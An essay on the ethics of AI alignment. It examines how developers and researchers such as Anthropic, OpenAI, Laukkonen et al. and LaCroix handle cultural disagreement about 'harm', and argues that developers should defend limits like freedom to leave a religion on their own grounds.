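The company that develops a model limits what the model will do, whatever a community decides. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic writes that it generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever people ordinarily mean by them, and it leaves open whether ethics is universal or varies between cultures. It wants Claude to act, where possible, in ways that people from many traditions could accept. In its Model Spec, as revised in 2025, OpenAI tells its models to answer most moral questions by giving relevant context, including different cultural views, without taking a side. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, which the models should clearly call wrong.

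Relying on the ordinary meaning of "good" is reasonable if communities share that concept, as many seem to. This works less well for "harm", which both companies also rely on. A devout saver who discovers that her account has been paying riba may think it has harmed her, though she has more money than before. An economist would see no harm. A developer who only tells a model to avoid harm leaves the model to choose between these views.

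Companies avoid some of this difficulty when they describe a forbidden act in plain terms. Anthropic, for instance, forbids Claude from helping anyone make weapons capable of killing large numbers of people. A Catholic, a Marxist and a Zande can all recognise mass killing, so a developer can impose this limit without first settling what harm is.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should avoid harm and also help people flourish. They warn that such systems could become paternalistic by pushing users towards someone else's idea of a good life. To prevent this, they propose that users and communities decide which goals a system pursues, and that many institutions, not one company, oversee it. They also reject the view that a system should satisfy every preference.

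This proposal works when users agree with their communities. Suppose a young man in a strict Muslim community asks an assistant how to tell his parents that he no longer believes. The community forbids leaving Islam, and its leaders have asked the developer for a system that upholds the faith. Even a perfect understanding of everyone's concepts would not settle whether the assistant should help him or refuse. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this, and that answering it is a matter of governance more than engineering. He wants institutions that let the people affected by a system challenge its goals.

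Such institutions would have to hear from the son as well as the leaders, which may be difficult if he can't safely speak in public. In the meantime, the developer has to choose. If it adopts the community's rule, it sides with the leaders, however neutral "respecting local values" may sound. If it treats the freedom to leave a religion as a limit that no community may override, as the United Nations' committee of experts does, it imposes its own view on people who reject it. There is a good case for imposing it here, because the son has much more to lose than the leaders. But the developer should defend the limit on those grounds, without pretending that it follows from a concept of harm that everyone shares.
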